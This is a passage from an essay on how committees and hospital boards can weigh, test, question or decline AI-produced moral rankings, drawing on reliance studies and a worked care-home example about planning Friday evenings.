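Links were the only addition that clearly helped people reject wrong answers. With links, people spent about 30 seconds longer on a wrong answer and 11 seconds longer on a right one. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and people rated an answer with links alone as less well justified than one with an explanation alone. People were also less likely to follow a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when its explanation was consistent (83%).

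Other recent experiments give no better reason to rely on explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 70% to 75% but did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37% of the time alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after reading its explanation, though the explanation made them more confident. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analysis written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy.

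In a moral ranking, a record of where each estimate came from serves the same purpose as a link. For example, it could name the nurse who said that a patient could survive the journey. The group should assign one member to check these records, since most people won't. The program could also show its calculation line by line. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), checking advice step by step helped people on hard tasks when the advice was misleading, but people who made mistakes along the way sometimes rejected good advice.

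Evidence on showing the program's uncertainty is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people who saw the AI's confidence followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But according to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), earlier studies found that confidence scores and hedged wording changed how often people accepted advice without making their decisions more accurate. The effect also depends on how the uncertainty is displayed. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more, and a more structured display led them to do fewer of their own checks.

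Showing uncertainty can also cause problems. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low displayed confidence made clinicians in breast cancer care agree with the AI less and take longer to make a diagnosis. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people scheduling nurses' shifts felt less confident when they saw how uncertain a forecast was, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did. If a board loses confidence after seeing a system's uncertainty, that loss may therefore not be justified.

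A confidence figure suits a moral ranking especially badly, because "80% confident" suggests a known rate of success and nobody has one. The board needs to know what would change the answer, in a form members can debate, such as "plan B wins if a two-hour journey counts as more than a minor harm." Beside that statement, the screen should name the person who loses most under each option and show any member or theory that ranks a different option from the system's first. This is a reasonable inference from how rankings go wrong, but the experiments above didn't test such a display.

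### After the ranking

Members then say in their own words why they support an option. Agreement on a verdict can hide disagreement about the reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, one adviser tells a woman to refuse a promotion because her children need her, and another tells her to refuse it because that leaves her free for a better offer. Two board members could similarly support transferring patients, one to protect the sickest and the other to save money. They would disagree if the transfers became more expensive, so the minutes should record both reasons.

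One member should argue against the top option. In *Better Together? The Role of Explanations in Supporting Novices* (2024; not the child-protection trial of similar name), people discussing a public AI system avoided disagreement and adopted one another's decisions. The paper suggests that the group lacked someone to argue the other side. Researchers have built chatbots for this role, but *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) notes that tests of such agents were short and done in laboratories.

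The group logs each decision, whether or not it followed the ranking, so that agreeing takes as much paperwork as disagreeing. But a log can lead members to reject the ranking too often if they worry about looking dependent on a machine. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), such worries made people follow the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, although they knew it was right 85% of the time and their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. The log should therefore record reasons and results, and nobody should use it to score members for independence.

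The group should tell the people affected by its choice while it can still change it. The notice should give the main reason for the choice, the facts about them that the group used, and the name of someone outside the group who will hear an appeal. For example, a hospital patient might appeal because her only carer can't travel. If her appeal succeeds, the hospital should look for other patients in the same position, because there are usually others who were harmed but didn't complain.

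### When should the program decline to rank?

Abstention makes sense when the program's grounds are weak or the options are too close. If its accuracy were measurable, the threshold would follow from the costs. Let *p* be the chance that its top option is right, *C* the cost of a wrong choice and *c* the cost of a full discussion. A discussion can also go wrong, with probability *q*. The program should offer a ranking only if (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *c* + *qC*, which means

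*p* > 1 − *q* − *c* ÷ *C*

If a mistake is 20 times as bad as the time lost to a discussion, and people would still get the answer wrong 10% of the time after discussing it, the group is better off following the program without a discussion only if the program is right more than 85% of the time.

A moral ranking has no agreed *p*, so the group needs a substitute. Members can write down the range of weights that each of them would defend before they see any result, so that they can't adjust the range until their favourite wins. The program then runs the case across that range and names a winner only if the same option wins throughout. Trying the rule on old cases shows whether it is practical. If the program names no winner in nearly all of them, it saves no time, and if it always names one, the range is probably too narrow.

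When the program abstains, it should not show a ranking. People can still adopt a ranking that comes with a warning, and the film experiments suggest that many would. Language models rarely abstain, even when offered a coin flip, so a rule outside the model has to determine when to abstain. Staff could ask the question with the options in both orders and in several wordings, and discard the ranking if the top option changes.

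The group's next step depends on why the program gave no answer. If a fact is missing, somebody should find it. If members disagree about values, they should discuss the options and vote. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, such as the last bed, the group can draw lots.

A lottery gives each claimant the same chance and leaves no room for favouritism. It is also honest, since a committee that keeps talking may only be inventing a reason to prefer one patient. One objection is that a lottery ignores small but real differences, which is a good objection if the differences matter morally, because then the claims weren't equal. But if one patient scores 71 and the other 70, and each score has an error of five points, the gap is almost no evidence that one claim is stronger.

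The group should decide beforehand which claims count as equal, then draw lots once, in front of a witness. It should not include a patient whose claim is clearly weaker, or draw lots when it could get the deciding fact with a phone call. If the same choice will come up again, taking turns is usually better, because everyone is then certain to get something.

### Testing the program before using it

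A group can find many of a system's faults by testing it on invented cases. The group changes one attribute at a time and compares the result with a prediction it wrote down beforehand. Some changes, such as changing a patient's name or the order of the options, should make no difference. Others should move the ranking in only one direction. In a formula based on need, for example, making a patient sicker should never move her down the ranking. A test of this kind exposed the liver score's mistake about cancer.

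The group should test the program on more than a handful of cases. If a program goes wrong in 5% of cases, 20 random tests will miss the fault 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and 60 will miss it about 5% of the time. Some tests should change two attributes at once, because changing one at a time misses faults that appear only in combination. The group should then run the program on its real list of people and count who wins and who loses by age, disability, distance from the hospital and anything else that might matter.

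Bellenguez and colleagues add that a model can work well in ordinary conditions and fail in exceptional ones, for example when people use a commercial supply-chain model for humanitarian relief. The hospital should therefore test the model on its worst winter as well as an average one. The researchers also ask how easily people could revise a model if the data, values or problem changed.

A public calculator, like the one for the liver score, lets people outside the group test the ranking. They know which cases to try because the cases are often their own. The group should also set a date for review and name events that would bring it forward, such as three successful appeals on the same point. If the date passes without a review, the group should stop using the ranking, because otherwise a busy committee will keep postponing the review.

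### Five people plan Friday evenings

Suppose the care home with nine residents asks a committee to plan its Fridays for the coming year. The members are the manager, a nurse, a night worker, a resident and another resident's daughter. Before they see any scores, three write down "late music", one writes "quiet games" and one writes "I don't know".

They then look for gaps. The resident asks whether the musicians could come in the afternoon. They can't, but they could finish before bedtime, so the committee adds an early concert. The night worker remembers the two neighbours whom late music would annoy. With both additions, the program's screen shows:

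| Option | Total | Lowest individual score |
|---|---|---|
| Early concert | 4.7 | −0.2 |
| Quiet games | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Late music | 3.2 | −1.6 |

The resident who hates late music has the lowest score for both kinds of music. The committee had agreed that "somewhat likely" could mean anything from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, the early concert beats the games by 4.2 to 3.6. At 0.6, the games win by 5.4 to 5.2. Late music comes last throughout that range, and also if the committee counts only the person who fares worst. So the program rules out late music but does not choose between the other two.

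The daughter, whose job is to argue against the concert, points out that the home promised quiet nights to that resident. The nurse asks the resident, who says that music ending at eight would keep the promise. Because the choice comes up every Friday, the committee decides to alternate concerts and games. The three members who wanted late music record what changed their minds. Two name the neighbours, and one the early concert. The committee posts a notice explaining how residents and neighbours can object. After eight Fridays, it will check how people slept and who came.

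Both improvements in this invented case came before anyone saw a score. The meeting might take an hour, which is too long to spend choosing one evening's entertainment but reasonable for planning a year of Fridays.

### When to ignore a ranking and when to follow it

A group should not use a ranking if it can't test how the program responds to changes, or if no member could explain the result to the person who loses most. It also should not use one if the case is unlike any the program was tested on, or if the program can't represent something that members think could decide the matter, such as a promise. Nor should it use one if members want the ranking mainly to justify a choice they have already made. In these cases the group can still use facts the program provides, or have it ask questions.

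Sometimes a group should follow the ranking without a fresh debate. A transplant team with only a few hours to use a liver has good reason to do so if

- the people affected had a say in the rule before anyone knew whom it would help
- the rule has passed its tests, and its review date hasn't gone by
- the case is of the kind the rule was meant for
- someone has checked the facts that went into it.

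A member who finds a wrong blood type should stop the process, but one who thinks the rule gives too much weight to age should follow it for the current decision, record her objection and raise it at the review. Lack of time does not by itself justify following an untested ranking, because the ranking is no more reliable when people are in a hurry. A group that expects emergencies should agree on its rule before the first one happens.
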